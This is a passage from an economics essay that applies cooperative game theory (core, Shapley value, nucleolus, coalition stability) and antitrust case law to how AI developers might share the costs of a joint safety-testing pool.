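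However, the Shapley value can fall outside the core. In the Swedish water study, three neighboring groups of municipalities would have paid 430,000 kronor more under it than for a system of their own. This cannot happen if the cost of adding a given member never rises as the group grows. *Notes on N-Person Games VII* (Shapley, 1965) showed that the value then lies at the center of gravity of the core's corners. Runway costs always have this property. The three developers' costs do not quite have it, because adding C to A costs $15 million but adding C to A and B costs $16 million, so the developers had to check the result against the core.

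### Protecting the group with the most reason to leave

Another natural choice is to split the $34 million in savings equally, so that A pays $48.7 million, B pays $28.7 million and C pays $18.7 million. This division is in the core, but A and B together pay $77.3 million, only slightly less than the $80 million it would cost them to work as a pair. If they could cut that cost by 4%, they would have a reason to leave.

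A group's margin is what it would pay on its own minus what its members pay in the pool. The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, is the division of costs that makes the smallest margin as large as possible, then does the same for the next smallest, and so on.

The tightest limits are on C's bill. If C pays *x* million dollars, its own margin is 30 − *x*, and the margin for A and B as a pair is 80 − (96 − *x*), or *x* − 16. These two margins always add up to 14, so the smaller one is largest when both are 7, which happens when C pays $23 million. A and B then pay the remaining $73 million. The margin for B and C as a pair is A's bill minus 36, and the margin for A and C is B's bill minus 21. These add up to 16, so the smaller one is largest when both are 8, which happens when A pays $44 million and B pays $29 million.

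The table compares the rules, with amounts rounded to the nearest $0.1 million. A negative margin means the group would do better by leaving.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | Smallest margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Equal shares | 32.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 | −4.0 (B and C) |
| Revenue shares | 67.2 | 19.2 | 9.6 | −7.2 (A alone) |
| Proportional to stand-alone cost | 44.3 | 29.5 | 22.2 | 6.2 (A and B) |
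| Equal savings | 48.7 | 28.7 | 18.7 | 2.7 (A and B) |
| Shapley value | 46.2 | 28.7 | 21.2 | 5.2 (A and B) |
| Nucleolus | 44.0 | 29.0 | 23.0 | 7.0 (A and B; C alone) |

B's bill varies by less than $1 million under the four stable rules, so the main dispute is between A and C, over a little more than $4 million. A should favor the nucleolus and C equal savings, and each can defend its choice on grounds of fairness.

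Sobolev identified a separate set of conditions for the nucleolus in 1975. Identical members must again pay the same. Moving a member's purely private costs into or out of the pool must not change its total bill. The rule must also be consistent, so that once some members have settled their shares, applying it again to what remains gives the others the same result. Suppose C has agreed to pay $23 million. With C as its only partner, A could pay the other $52 million of their joint cost, while B could pay $37 million under the same arrangement. If A and B apply the two-party formula from the earlier bargain to the remaining $73 million, A pays half of that sum plus half of the $15 million difference, which is $44 million again. Without consistency, A and B might want to reopen the deal as soon as C had signed.

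The drawback of the nucleolus is that a group's bill can fall when the total cost rises. If the Swedish project had cost 4 million kronor more than planned, the nucleolus would have cut one group's bill by 490,000 kronor, which would be hard to justify to the other members. The Shapley value avoids this by dividing any overrun equally, but Young and colleagues object that a very small participant would then pay as much of it as a very large one. They prefer a variant of the nucleolus that divides overruns in proportion to each member's savings.

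Young proved that with five or more members, no rule can both choose a division in the core whenever one exists and guarantee that a member's bill never falls because a group it belongs to has become more expensive. A pool whose members can leave each year probably has to prioritize choosing a division in the core, since an occasional bill that falls when costs rise does less damage than losing several members. A pool with long contracts can give more weight to predictable bills.

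### Dams in the Tennessee Valley

US officials faced this problem before game theorists had defined the core. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency, built dams that served navigation, flood control and electricity generation at once. A statute, *Allocation and charge of value and cost of plants to particular objects*, required its board to decide how much of the cost to charge to each purpose. The decision mattered because TVA's electricity prices were a yardstick for private companies' prices. Time reported in 1938 that TVA's ousted chairman, Arthur Morgan, had accused a fellow director, David Lilienthal, of wanting to charge most of the costs to navigation and flood control, which would make public power look cheap.

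Young gives cost estimates based on TVA data, shown here in millions of dollars.

| Purposes served | Cost |
|---|---:|
| Navigation | 163.5 |
| Flood control | 140.8 |
| Power | 250.1 |
| Navigation and flood control | 301.6 |
| Navigation and power | 378.8 |
| Flood control and power | 367.4 |
| All three | 412.6 |

Separate systems would have cost $554.4 million, so combining them saved about a quarter. In 1942 the economist J. S. Ransmeier proposed the core condition, which is that no purpose or combination of purposes should be charged more than an alternative built for it alone would cost. *Game theory and the Tennessee Valley Authority* (Heaney and Straffin, 1981) later analyzed the case using cooperative game theory.

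Water engineers developed a method that needs fewer estimates than the Shapley value once there are more than three purposes. They first charge each purpose its separable cost, the amount they would save by dropping it from the full project. They then divide the remaining cost in proportion to each purpose's stand-alone cost minus its separable cost. With the TVA figures, this method charges navigation $117.5 million, flood control $99.2 million and power $196 million. The Shapley value gives $117.8 million, $100.8 million and $194 million, and both divisions are in the core. The engineers' method would also suit A, B and C, who would pay $45.7 million, $28.7 million and $21.6 million.

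Both methods can give poor results when cooperation saves less. Young supposes that the full TVA project costs $515 million while the alternatives cost the same as before. The Shapley value then falls outside the core, because navigation and power together pay more than a system for just those two would cost. The engineers' method stays in the core, but a further overrun of $3 million reduces power's bill by $169,000. The overrun raises each of the three separable costs by $3 million, so $6 million less remains to divide, and power had been paying almost two-thirds of that remainder.

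Ransmeier found that TVA used a formula, a forerunner of the engineers' method, and rounded the results, although TVA said that it relied on judgment and not on any one formula. In 1945 its calculation for dividing $345.6 million of joint costs gave 30.2% to navigation, 29.5% to flood control and 40.3% to power, and TVA charged them 30%, 30% and 40%. AI developers may settle on round numbers in the same way, as long as the rounded shares stay in the core. The case is weaker evidence about whether members will stay, because TVA was dividing costs among the purposes of its own project, not among members that could leave.

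### When no division is stable

Suppose the joint body turns out to be expensive to run, and the cost of full cooperation rises from $96 million to $109 million. Full cooperation is still the cheapest arrangement, because the next cheapest, in which A and B form a pair and C works alone, costs $110 million. But no division of the $109 million will keep all three developers in the pool.

They now save $21 million in total. A and B have a reason to leave unless they save at least $20 million between them. The same is true of A and C below $15 million, and of B and C below $10 million. These three minimums add up to $45 million and count each developer twice, so the three developers would need to save at least $22.5 million in total. Because they save less than that, any division of the cost gives at least one pair a reason to leave, which means the core is empty.

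Negotiations could then cycle through the same partnerships. A and B might form a pair and save $10 million each. C, which now saves nothing, could offer A $12 million of the $15 million they would save together. B, now alone, could offer C $5 million of the $10 million they would save together. A, now alone, could win B back by offering it $8 million of their $20 million. C would be left out again and have a reason to make A another offer.

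Shapley (1967), in *On balanced sets and cores*, gives a general test for whether the core is empty, which the mathematician Olga Bondareva found independently. Imagine that each developer divides its year among several coalitions, and that each coalition operates for the same fraction of the year for all its members. The core contains at least one division exactly when no such timetable costs less than full cooperation. In symbols, the requirement is

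Σ λ(*S*) *c*(*S*) ≥ *c*(*N*)

for every set of non-negative weights λ(*S*) in which the weights of the coalitions containing any given member add up to 1. If each pair works together for half the year, every developer is busy all year, and the total cost is half of 80 + 75 + 60, or $107.5 million. The three developers therefore have a stable division if full cooperation costs $107.5 million or less, and none if it costs more.

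A small change can restore stability. A subsidy of $1.5 million a year would bring the cost down from $109 million to the limit. The members could instead agree to charge any group that leaves, which works only if they can enforce the charge. Young and colleagues describe a method for finding the smallest uniform charge that would keep everyone in the pool. Here it is $1 million, and A would pay $48 million, B $33 million and C $28 million.

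An empty core is more likely when savings per member peak before everyone has joined. In another example from Young and colleagues, seven identical users save 63 units together, or 9 each, while any five of them could save 48, or 9.6 each. However the seven divide their savings, some group of five gets no more than 45 and would gain by leaving. An evaluation pool could also have an empty core if its sixth and seventh members mostly lengthened queues and added legal work.

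### What the calculations take for granted

To use these rules fully, the developers must know what the work would cost every possible coalition. Three developers can form seven coalitions, and six can form 63. The 18 Swedish municipalities could form 262,143, so Young and colleagues combined them into six units. AI developers would also have to estimate what rivals could achieve without them, using figures the rivals might prefer to distort. Young reports a proof by Theodore Groves that no rule for dividing the full cost of a common service can both lead to the best level of service and give every user a reason to report its needs truthfully.

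A cost table also omits how much the tests are worth to each member. Suppose C would pay up to $20 million for a year of testing and would otherwise do none. Including C is worthwhile because that adds only $16 million to the bill. But C would refuse to pay $21.2 million under the Shapley value or $23 million under the nucleolus. It would accept $18.7 million under an equal split of the savings in the original table.

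The core also assumes that members can divide costs however they like, using cash if necessary. If a charter fixed fees at 70%, 20% and 10% and banned side payments, A would stay out even though everyone could gain from cooperation. B and C would have to refund at least $8.2 million of A's fee to reach a division in the core.

Finally, each coalition's cost must not depend on what outsiders do. Sandholm, Larson and colleagues note in *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees* that this condition often fails when groups share scarce resources or have conflicting goals. If A and B hired most of the available evaluators, C would pay more than $30 million to test alone. If their joint certificate also drew customers away from C, the cost of testing alone would understate what C would lose by staying out.

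## Why might a developer stay out when everyone would gain from joining?

Developers outside a pool still benefit from any public trust it creates. Economists call a coalition's effect on outsiders an externality. Because of this benefit, a developer may prefer to stay out and let the others pay, even if it would rather be in a pool with everyone than have no pool.

### When a coalition is stable

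The usual test of stability comes from research on cartels. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (1983), d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues studied an industry where a cartel sets the price and the other firms sell as much as they like at that price. Members hold back output to keep the price up, so outsiders always earn more than members. The economist George Stigler had noticed the same problem with mergers, whose promoters could expect "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation" from each firm.

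But a firm that leaves the cartel causes the price to fall, which may cost it more than it gains by selling more. If *M*(*k*) is a member's profit in a cartel of *k* firms and *O*(*k*) is an outsider's profit, the cartel is stable when it meets two conditions:

- **Internal stability.** No member gains by leaving: *M*(*k*) ≥ *O*(*k* − 1).
- **External stability.** No outsider gains by joining: *O*(*k*) ≥ *M*(*k* + 1).

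A member thinking of leaving therefore has to consider what outsiders would earn after it left, which may be less than they earn now.

d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that any finite number of identical firms can form at least one stable cartel. Start with one firm and add others one at a time, for as long as the next firm gains by joining. When this process stops, the cartel is stable, because the last firm to join has no reason to leave and the next has no reason to join. In their numerical example, the only stable cartel has three firms, however many more there are in the industry.

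Economists later applied the test to environmental treaties, which countries are free to refuse. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, found that stable coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that when many countries share a resource, treaties can achieve little more than no cooperation would. The history of climate treaties is at least consistent with these findings. Almost every country signed the 1992 climate convention, which set no specific targets, but only 38 states accepted emission ceilings under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol (Finus 2008, *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*).

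### Why no more than three stay

The small-coalition result follows from a short calculation. Suppose identical developers each decide how much safety research to publish. Each unit is worth *b* to every developer, including those that did not help produce it. Producing *q* units costs a developer *cq*²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last.

A developer acting alone stops producing research when the next unit would cost it more than *b*, at *q* = *b*/*c*. Members of a coalition of size *k* also count the benefit to one another, so each produces *k* times as much. With research measured in units of *b*/*c* and money in units of *b*²/*c*, an outsider produces 1 and a member produces *k*.

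If a member leaves, its own output falls from *k* to 1, and each of the other *k* − 1 members cuts its output from *k* to *k* − 1. Total research falls by 2(*k* − 1), so the departing developer loses that much benefit. It also saves (*k*² − 1)/2 in costs. Its gain from staying is therefore

2(*k* − 1) − (*k*² − 1)/2 = −(*k* − 1)(*k* − 3)/2.

A developer gains by staying in a coalition of two, is indifferent in a coalition of three and loses by staying in a larger one. By convention, indifferent members stay, so the limit is three members. The formula does not include the number of developers in the industry, so this limit is the same for five developers as for fifty.

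The table shows the payoffs when there are six developers.

| Coalition size | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No coalition | – | 5.5 | – |
| 2 | 6 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 17.5 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 13.5 | 25.5 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 18 | – | 25.5 |

If all six developers cooperated, each would get a payoff of 18, more than three times what it gets with no coalition. But each would do even better by staying out while the other five cooperated. If only three join, the six developers together get 32% of the possible gain from cooperation. With twelve developers, a coalition of three would achieve about 8%.

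The limit of three depends on how costs rise with output. *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) proves that the limit holds for linear benefits whenever the cost of an extra unit rises at a steady or increasing rate. If that cost levels off, a stable coalition can be any size. A newcomer loses money by raising its own output, but gains when the existing members raise theirs in response. If extra output is cheap beyond a certain point, the members' response may be large enough to make joining worthwhile. Safety research could have costs like this if a team is expensive to set up but can run further tests cheaply.

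Differences between the parties can make a coalition even harder to sustain. Three identical members are only just willing to stay, so a small difference can make one leave. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022) proves that when countries differ in size, at most two stay in its model's coalition. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) review the literature in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* and report that another model with unequal countries allows large coalitions, but only if they include countries that contribute little. Laboratory evidence also supports the prediction that coalitions will be small. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010) found that only a few players joined when the rules required members to take full account of one another's benefits.

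Stability also depends on what a member expects to happen after it leaves. Research that uses the core often finds that a treaty among all countries can last. As Grabisch and colleagues explain, this research gets that result because it assumes that the whole agreement collapses if anyone leaves. Under that assumption, a developer that left the coalition of six in the example would get 5.5 instead of 18, so it would stay. The usual stability test assumes instead that the other five carry on together.

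The economists Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis took a position between these two by assuming that members look ahead to further departures. Under this assumption, a coalition of five is stable in the table's example. If one of the five left, another would follow, and the first to leave would end up with 11.5 instead of 13.5. A coalition of six would still lose a member, because the remaining five would stay together. Developers that look ahead could therefore achieve 80% of the possible gain, with one of them free-riding.

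Asking less of each member may help too. Karp and Simon cite earlier work showing that coalitions with modest aims can do better than those that try to maximize their joint benefit. Suppose members produce only half as much as would be best for the coalition. Each of the six developers then gets 13.5 and would get 13 by leaving, so they all stay. They achieve 64% of the possible gain, twice as much as three fully committed members do. This works only if the remaining members cut their output when someone leaves, which they may be reluctant to do once they have hired staff.

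### Deciding whether to attend the talks

According to the Coase theorem, people who can make and enforce agreements at no cost will bargain their way to an efficient outcome. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, Dixit and Olson (1997; journal version 2000) object that a party can choose not to bargain at all. In their model, each party first decides independently whether to take part. Only the participants then bargain, and they do so efficiently.

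Suppose six developers could build a testing facility for $120 million. The facility would be worth $50 million to each of them, whether or not they paid, perhaps because customers would trust the whole industry more. If only two developers attend the talks, they will not build it, because together they value it at $100 million. If three or more attend, they will build it and split the cost equally.

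If all six developers attend, each pays $20 million and gains a net $30 million. If only three attend, each of them pays $40 million and gains a net $10 million, while each absent developer gains $50 million. A group of three is stable because an attendee that dropped out would lose the facility, and an absent developer that joined would pay $30 million for something it already gets free. But there are 20 possible groups of three, and every developer would rather be one of the three that stay out.

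Developers that cannot coordinate may each attend with some probability *p*. In an equilibrium where *p* is the same for all six and lies between 0 and 1, each must expect to do equally well by attending or staying away. Attending pays off when exactly two of the other five attend, because the developer then makes the facility possible and gains $10 million. When three, four or five others attend, they would build it anyway, so attending just costs the developer $30 million, $24 million or $20 million. Weighting each amount by its probability gives

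10 × 10*p*²(1 − *p*)³ = 30 × 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 24 × 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + 20 × *p*⁵.

The solution is *p* ≈ 0.23, so each developer attends about 23% of the time. At least three developers attend only about 14% of the time, so the facility usually goes unbuilt. Each developer can expect to gain $4.1 million, compared with $30 million if they all attended. With twelve developers and the same facility, the chance of building it falls to about 8%.

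Even a small cost of attending the talks can make this worse. If sending lawyers and engineers costs each developer more than about $0.6 million, nobody attends in the only equilibrium where all six behave alike. Dixit and Olson found outcomes ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs eliminated the efficient one.

Hong and Lim (2016) tested the model in a laboratory. The players did not reach full efficiency, but they did better than the theory predicted, especially in larger groups. Letting them talk beforehand made little difference. People therefore probably do better than the 14% figure, though they still have real reasons to stay out.

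A cheaper facility may also attract fewer members. If it cost $90 million, two developers would be enough to build it, and the stable number of members would fall from three to two. If it cost $260 million, all six developers would be needed, and each would pay $43.3 million because the project would fail if any one of them stayed out. Karp and Simon describe the same effect in a treaty model where countries can cut pollution at a constant cost up to a limit.

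### Withholding the benefits

Free-riding ends if the pool can keep outsiders from benefiting. Suppose the $120 million facility is useful only to developers that can test their models in it, and the members never admit latecomers. A developer then gains $30 million by joining and nothing by staying out, so all six join.

However, the members may not keep to that policy. Once they have built the facility, they would profit from selling access to a latecomer at almost any price. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) shows how this encourages parties to wait. In one of its examples, two families on an island want an electricity cable. If they buy one together, each gains 8. If one family refuses to help and negotiates access later, it gains 10 and the other gains 5. The family that buys alone also chooses a lower-quality cable, because it has to share the value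 with its neighbour.

Their later paper, *Confining the Coase Theorem*, considers contract negotiations more generally and finds that two parties reach an efficient outcome, but three or more may not when participation is voluntary. Latecomers are therefore a greater concern in a pool of several developers than in a pool of two.

A developer has reason to wait when late entry costs less than a founder's share of the facility. Suppose a latecomer and the pool split the $50 million value of access equally, so the latecomer pays $25 million. If the facility costs $120 million, each founder in a pool of six pays only $20 million and has no reason to wait. If it costs $180 million, each founder pays $30 million, and waiting is cheaper. A stable pool would then have only two founders. They would collect $100 million in fees from the other four developers and gain $10 million each, while the latecomers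 would gain $25 million each.

The founders could deal with this by writing a late-entry fee into the charter. In the second case it would have to be more than $30 million. They would also need to make the fee hard to waive, since a latecomer could offer them $25 million that they would not otherwise get.

### Minimum participation rules

A pool that cannot exclude outsiders can adopt a minimum participation rule, under which the agreement takes effect only once a set number of parties has joined. If the six developers require all six to sign, each chooses between gaining $30 million and gaining nothing, so nobody can free-ride.

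The members may be tempted to break their own rule that all six must join. If five sign and the sixth refuses, the five could still build the facility for $24 million each and gain $26 million each. A developer that expects this will hold out. The rule is more believable if the five cannot waive it themselves, for instance because an outside funder will pay its grant only if all six join.

*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) suggests that people may enforce such a rule even when it costs them money. Participants in its experiment played 20 rounds in groups of four. Each round, every player received 20 points and could contribute some or all of them to a common fund. Each point contributed returned 0.4 points to every player in one version and 0.65 in another, so the group gained from contributions but each player did better by keeping the points.

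Before contributing, players could volunteer for an organization whose members had to contribute everything. Members split its running cost of two points. After learning how many had volunteered, each volunteer could veto the organization. Non-volunteers were still free to contribute nothing. The experiment had 164 participants, including control groups that played without the option of an organization.

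When the return was 0.4, an organization of three was profitable for its members. Each would earn about 23.3 points, compared with 20 if nobody contributed, while the fourth player would contribute nothing and earn 44. Players who cared only about their own points should have accepted this, and exactly three would join in the equilibrium that Kosfeld and colleagues consider most natural for such players. When the return was 0.65, two members were enough to make an organization profitable.

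| Result | Return of 0.4 | Return of 0.65 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Smallest profitable organization | 3 members | 2 members |
| Proposed organizations that went ahead | 43% | 61% |
| Share of these that included all four players | 83% | 68% |
| Went ahead when three volunteered | 23% | 37% |
| Went ahead when all four volunteered | 69% | 91% |
| Average contribution with the option of an organization | 10.6 points | 14.1 points |
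| Average contribution without it | 5.0 points | 12.4 points |

Most groups of three turned down a profitable deal because it would have let the fourth player free-ride. These vetoes look deliberate, since volunteers mostly expected from the start that everyone would volunteer, and organizations of all four players became more common as the game went on. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the vetoes to a dislike of unequal outcomes, which would also explain why there were fewer vetoes when the return was higher and players gave up more by rejecting a deal.

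A developer therefore has less reason than the theory implies to expect its rivals to go ahead without it. The same behavior also makes it more likely that no organization forms. In the high-return version, groups that failed to form one contributed 8.5 points on average, compared with 12.4 in groups that never had the option, though this difference was only marginally significant. Having the option clearly raised contributions only in the low-return version. In the high-return version, groups with the option averaged 14.1 points overall, and the difference from 12.4 could easily be due to chance.

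Participants in the experiment earned about €24 each, and boards deciding over $20 million may be less willing to give up a profit for the sake of fairness. But developers, unlike the participants, are business rivals. Letting a competitor free-ride leaves it with $20 million to spend on something else, which is a commercial reason to refuse.

### Paying, punishing and trying again

Members could pay others to join. Carraro and Siniscalco found that transfers financed by the members' own gains can enlarge a coalition, even until it includes everyone, if some parties commit to staying.

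The safety-research table shows how this might work. Suppose three developers commit themselves and the other three don't. With all six cooperating, each gets 18, but any uncommitted developer could get 25.5 by leaving. The committed three could pay the others 7.5 each to stay. They would each have 10.5 left, more than the 7.5 they get in a coalition of three. But the uncommitted developers would get more than twice as much as the committed ones, so everyone would want someone else to commit first.

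Penalties avoid rewarding holdouts. In the facility example, a developer gains $50 million by staying out of a full pool and $30 million as a member, so a penalty of more than $20 million would make joining the better choice. Dixit and Olson also outline a form of coercion that would restore efficiency. Somebody with power over the holdout has to impose the penalty, such as a government that requires every frontier developer to join or pay for equivalent tests. Members that punish a rival themselves may face challenges under competition law.

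The penalty could instead fall on developers that leave. Grabisch and colleagues find that an exit charge can enlarge a stable coalition because it offsets what a member would gain by free-riding. But only members face the charge, so it may discourage some developers from joining.

Developers that fail to agree can usually meet again, which makes it easier to wait for an absent party. Suppose five of the six turn up. They could build the facility at once and gain $26 million each, or wait for the sixth and gain $30 million each one round later. If a dollar next round is worth 90 cents today, waiting is worth $27 million, so they wait if they believe the sixth will come next time. The sixth has then only delayed its own gain, and would have done better by attending the first round. But if another round of talks costs each of the five more than about $1.1 million, they do better by going ahead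 without the sixth, and the sixth again does better by staying away.

Members that deal with each other repeatedly can also threaten to close the facility for good if anyone stops paying its annual share. If the figures above were annual, this would deter any developer that cared enough about future years. But closing the facility would cost each of the other five $26 million a year, so they would be tempted to forgive. One of Barrett's two treaty models allows only punishments that the parties would not later agree to cancel. Under that model too, a treaty achieves little more than no cooperation when there are many countries. Barrett later found in *A Theory of International Co-operation* (1998) that, depending on the problem, full cooperation can be unsustainable with only three countries or sustainable with as many as 200.

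All these membership models assume that members keep their promises. Finus treats breaking an agreement's rules as a separate kind of free-riding from refusing to join. A developer could pay its fees in full but lend the pool its least experienced testers, or submit a model only after deciding to release it.

### Which benefits of testing invite free-riding

The testing facility example shows how much of the benefit can reach outsiders before free-riding becomes a problem. Suppose members get the full $50 million and outsiders get a fraction. Once a pool of three exists, a fourth developer would gain $20 million by joining, a fifth $26 million and a sixth $30 million.

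If less than 40% of the benefit reaches outsiders, they get under $20 million each, and all six developers join. If more than 60% does, they get over $30 million each, and the pool stays at three. Between 40% and 60%, pools of three and six are both stable. At 50%, for example, an outsider gets $25 million, which is enough to keep a fourth developer from joining a pool of three, but a sixth would join a pool of five. A minimum participation rule set at five would then be enough to bring in all six.

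Certificates and other benefits that the pool can easily withhold are near the bottom of this range, as are the savings in the example with A, B and C. A developer that stays out of that pool still has to pay for its own tests, so free-riding does not explain a refusal to join. A dispute over cost shares is a more likely reason.

Published threat models and testing methods are among the easiest parts of a pool's work for a developer to use without joining. A pool that publishes most of its work could still attract members by reserving some services for them, as long as those services are worth more to a developer than the fee it would pay.

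It is harder to say whether the models above apply to public trust and the prevention of disasters. In those models, one party's contribution can replace another's. Ellingsen and Paltseva point out that this makes staying away attractive. They add that a beekeeper and an orchard owner have no such reason to avoid a deal, because each one's investment makes the other's more valuable. One developer's threat model can often replace another's, but testing five companies' models does not show that the sixth company's model is safe. If an accident at any one company would destroy trust in all of them, a developer that stays out and leaves its model untested risks its own share of the benefit, much as it would under a rule requiring everyone to join.

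A developer that stays out could still test its own model thoroughly and leave the others to pay for shared research. This would be harder if customers came to expect the pool's certificate, because outsiders would then lose business to members instead of benefiting from the pool.

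## When can members shut out a rival, and does competition law allow it?

If customers expect the pool's certificate, the members can charge a newcomer more to join. In the running example, C adds $16 million a year to A and B's joint bill and could test alone for $30 million, so all three gain if C joins and pays an amount between the two. This range assumes that A and B's cooperation doesn't affect C while C stays outside.

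If A and B publish tests that save C $12 million of its own work, C will pay at most $18 million to join. Suppose instead that they issue a certificate but publish nothing, and C loses $15 million a year in profit without one. C will then pay up to $45 million. The table shows, in millions of dollars, what happens if A and B negotiate as one party and split the gain equally with C.

| C's position outside the pool | Least A and B accept | Most C pays | C's bill |
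|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tests alone at full cost | 16 | 30 | 23 |
| Uses published tests worth 12 | 16 | 18 | 17 |
| Loses 15 without a certificate | 16 | 45 | 30.5 |
| Both | 16 | 33 | 24.5 |

In the third case, C joins and pays $30.5 million, which is more than it would pay if A and B had never worked together. The core's cap on each developer's bill at its stand-alone cost doesn't prevent this, because that cap came from a cost table with no externalities. A and B also have a reason to keep their tests secret, since publishing them would lose $6 million a year in fees from C, whether or not A and B issue a certificate.

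A and B may also pick up some of the business that C loses. If $10 million of C's lost profit goes to them, they give that up by admitting C, so they will want at least $26 million. They would refuse C at any price if keeping it out were worth more than $29 million a year to them, almost twice what C loses. Taking over C's customers would rarely bring in that much. Exclusion is more likely to be worth it if A and B can then raise their prices, because customers would pay for part of the gain. A flat refusal deserves more suspicion than a high fee, but it does not prove that A and B want to raise prices, because they may fear that C would leak their secrets.

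### Staying away from the contest

A developer can sometimes do better by not applying. In *Strategic Nonparticipation* (1996), Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu studied sales in which the losing bidders care who wins, as when competing companies bid for a patent. They showed that a buyer may gain by staying away, even though a rival's win would still harm it.

Suppose A and B have room for one more member. They sell the place by sealed bids, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. The place is worth $14 million to C, $12 million to D and $8 million to E. C and E sell to the same customers, so E loses $12 million if C gets in, and C loses $3 million if E gets in. Nobody loses anything if D gets in.

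If everyone knows that C will not bid, D outbids E and C loses nothing. If C bids, E will go as high as $20 million, which is the place's value to E plus the loss E would avoid. C will go no higher than $17 million, so E wins and C is $3 million worse off than if it had not bid. C cannot solve this by promising to bid low, because if E believed the promise and bid only $8 million, C would want to break it and outbid D.

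C stays out of the pool to avoid provoking E. This differs from free-riding because C gets no benefit from the pool. The tactic works only if C can convince E that it is out, perhaps by signing a long contract with a commercial evaluator, and it matters only when places are scarce.

### Why members may stop admitting rivals

Francis Bloch (1995), in *Endogenous Structures of Association in Oligopolies*, asked how large an association of competitors would grow if each new member lowered every member's production costs. In the model, a firm proposes an association, which forms if all proposed members agree. The remaining firms do the same, and then all firms compete for customers. A new member lowers the existing members' costs but also becomes a stronger competitor.

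Bloch found that the firms form two associations, the larger containing about three-quarters of the industry. With *n* identical firms, its size is close to (3*n* + 1)/4. For six developers the formula gives 4.75, so five join and one is left out.

To see why, suppose a developer working alone has a cost of $59 a unit, and each additional partner lowers that cost by $1. The price is $100 minus $1 for every million units the industry sells. The table gives annual profits in millions of dollars.

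| Associations | Profit of each firm in the largest | Profit of each other firm | Price per unit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 34.3 | – | $64.9 |
| Four firms and two | 47.0 | 23.6 | $62.9 |
| Five firms and one | 49.0 | 9.0 | $62.0 |
| All six | 43.2 | – | $60.6 |

The five members refuse to admit the sixth on equal terms because each would lose $5.8 million. The sixth would gain $34.2 million by joining, which is more than the five's combined loss of $29.1 million. An entrance fee between those two amounts, though high, would get the sixth developer admitted and leave all six better off, and customers would pay less for the product. Firms in Bloch's model cannot pay such a fee.

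Bloch's model fits shared processing better than shared test design. Cheaper processing lowers a rival's cost of serving each customer, which makes it more competitive on price. Test design costs the same however many customers a developer serves, so a rival that saves money on it has less reason to cut prices. Members of a pool that shares only test design should therefore be more willing to admit everyone than Bloch's result implies.

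### When sharing research reduces it

Even an association open to the whole industry can harm the public if its members agree to do less research. *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development* (Katz 1986) models firms that choose whether to join a research agreement, how to share its costs and results, and how much research to do, and then compete for customers. Sharing avoids duplicate work, and a firm does more research when others pay part of the cost. But if every competitor gets the same improvement, competition passes much of the benefit to customers, so the members may prefer to spend less on research.

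Katz found that industry-wide agreements are more likely to benefit society when the members' products compete only weakly, when research results would leak to rivals anyway, and when the research is basic. Frontier developers compete hard, which makes an agreement among them less likely to benefit society. The other two conditions favor an agreement, because developers can often learn one another's published methods and work on threat models is closer to basic research than to product development.

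*Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (1992), by Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang, distinguishes sharing results from agreeing on how much to spend. When firms in their model share all their results but set their own budgets, each relies on the others, so they make less technical progress and charge higher prices than if they worked separately. When they also set their budgets jointly, the combined benefit to customers and firms is usually the highest of any arrangement in the paper.

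This is an argument for fixed contributions. Developers that promise to exchange whatever tests they produce may produce fewer, and a pool with an agreed budget avoids that problem. But both papers study research that improves products or makes them cheaper, and neither measures the value of preventing an accident.

### What US courts have required of joint ventures

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing between competitors, without examining their effects. They judge most joint ventures under the "rule of reason", by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A group boycott, in which competitors together deny a rival something it needs, can fall under either approach. Three Supreme Court cases show when each applies.

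In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), a group of railroads had bought the bridges, ferries and terminals at St. Louis. No other railroad could pass through the city without using them, and a new owner could join only if every existing owner agreed. The Supreme Court let the association stand because a unified terminal was useful. But it ordered the owners to admit any other railroad on just and reasonable terms that put it on an equal footing, and to let railroads that did not want to join use the facilities for a reasonable charge.

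*Associated Press v. United States* (1945) concerned a news cooperative with more than 1,200 member newspapers. Most applicants could join easily. If an applicant competed with a member and that member objected, the membership voted on the application. A competing applicant also had to pay 10% of everything the members in its city and field had contributed since 1900. A new morning paper in New York would have owed about $1.4 million. The Court held the rules illegal even though other news agencies existed. The cooperative could still set conditions for membership, but it could not consider whether an applicant would compete with a member.

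*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) gave members more freedom to exclude a rival. A buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers had expelled one of them without notice or a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the expulsion was not automatically illegal, because a cooperative needs rules to function and the expelled retailer had not shown that this cooperative had market power or controlled something essential for competing. Without such a showing, a court has to examine the expulsion's actual effects on competition.

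An evaluation pool can therefore be fairly selective if it is one of several sources of credible tests, but it has much less freedom if customers or governments will accept only its certificate. The certificate that raises C's maximum fee from $30 million to $45 million also makes a court more likely to require the pool to admit C on reasonable terms.

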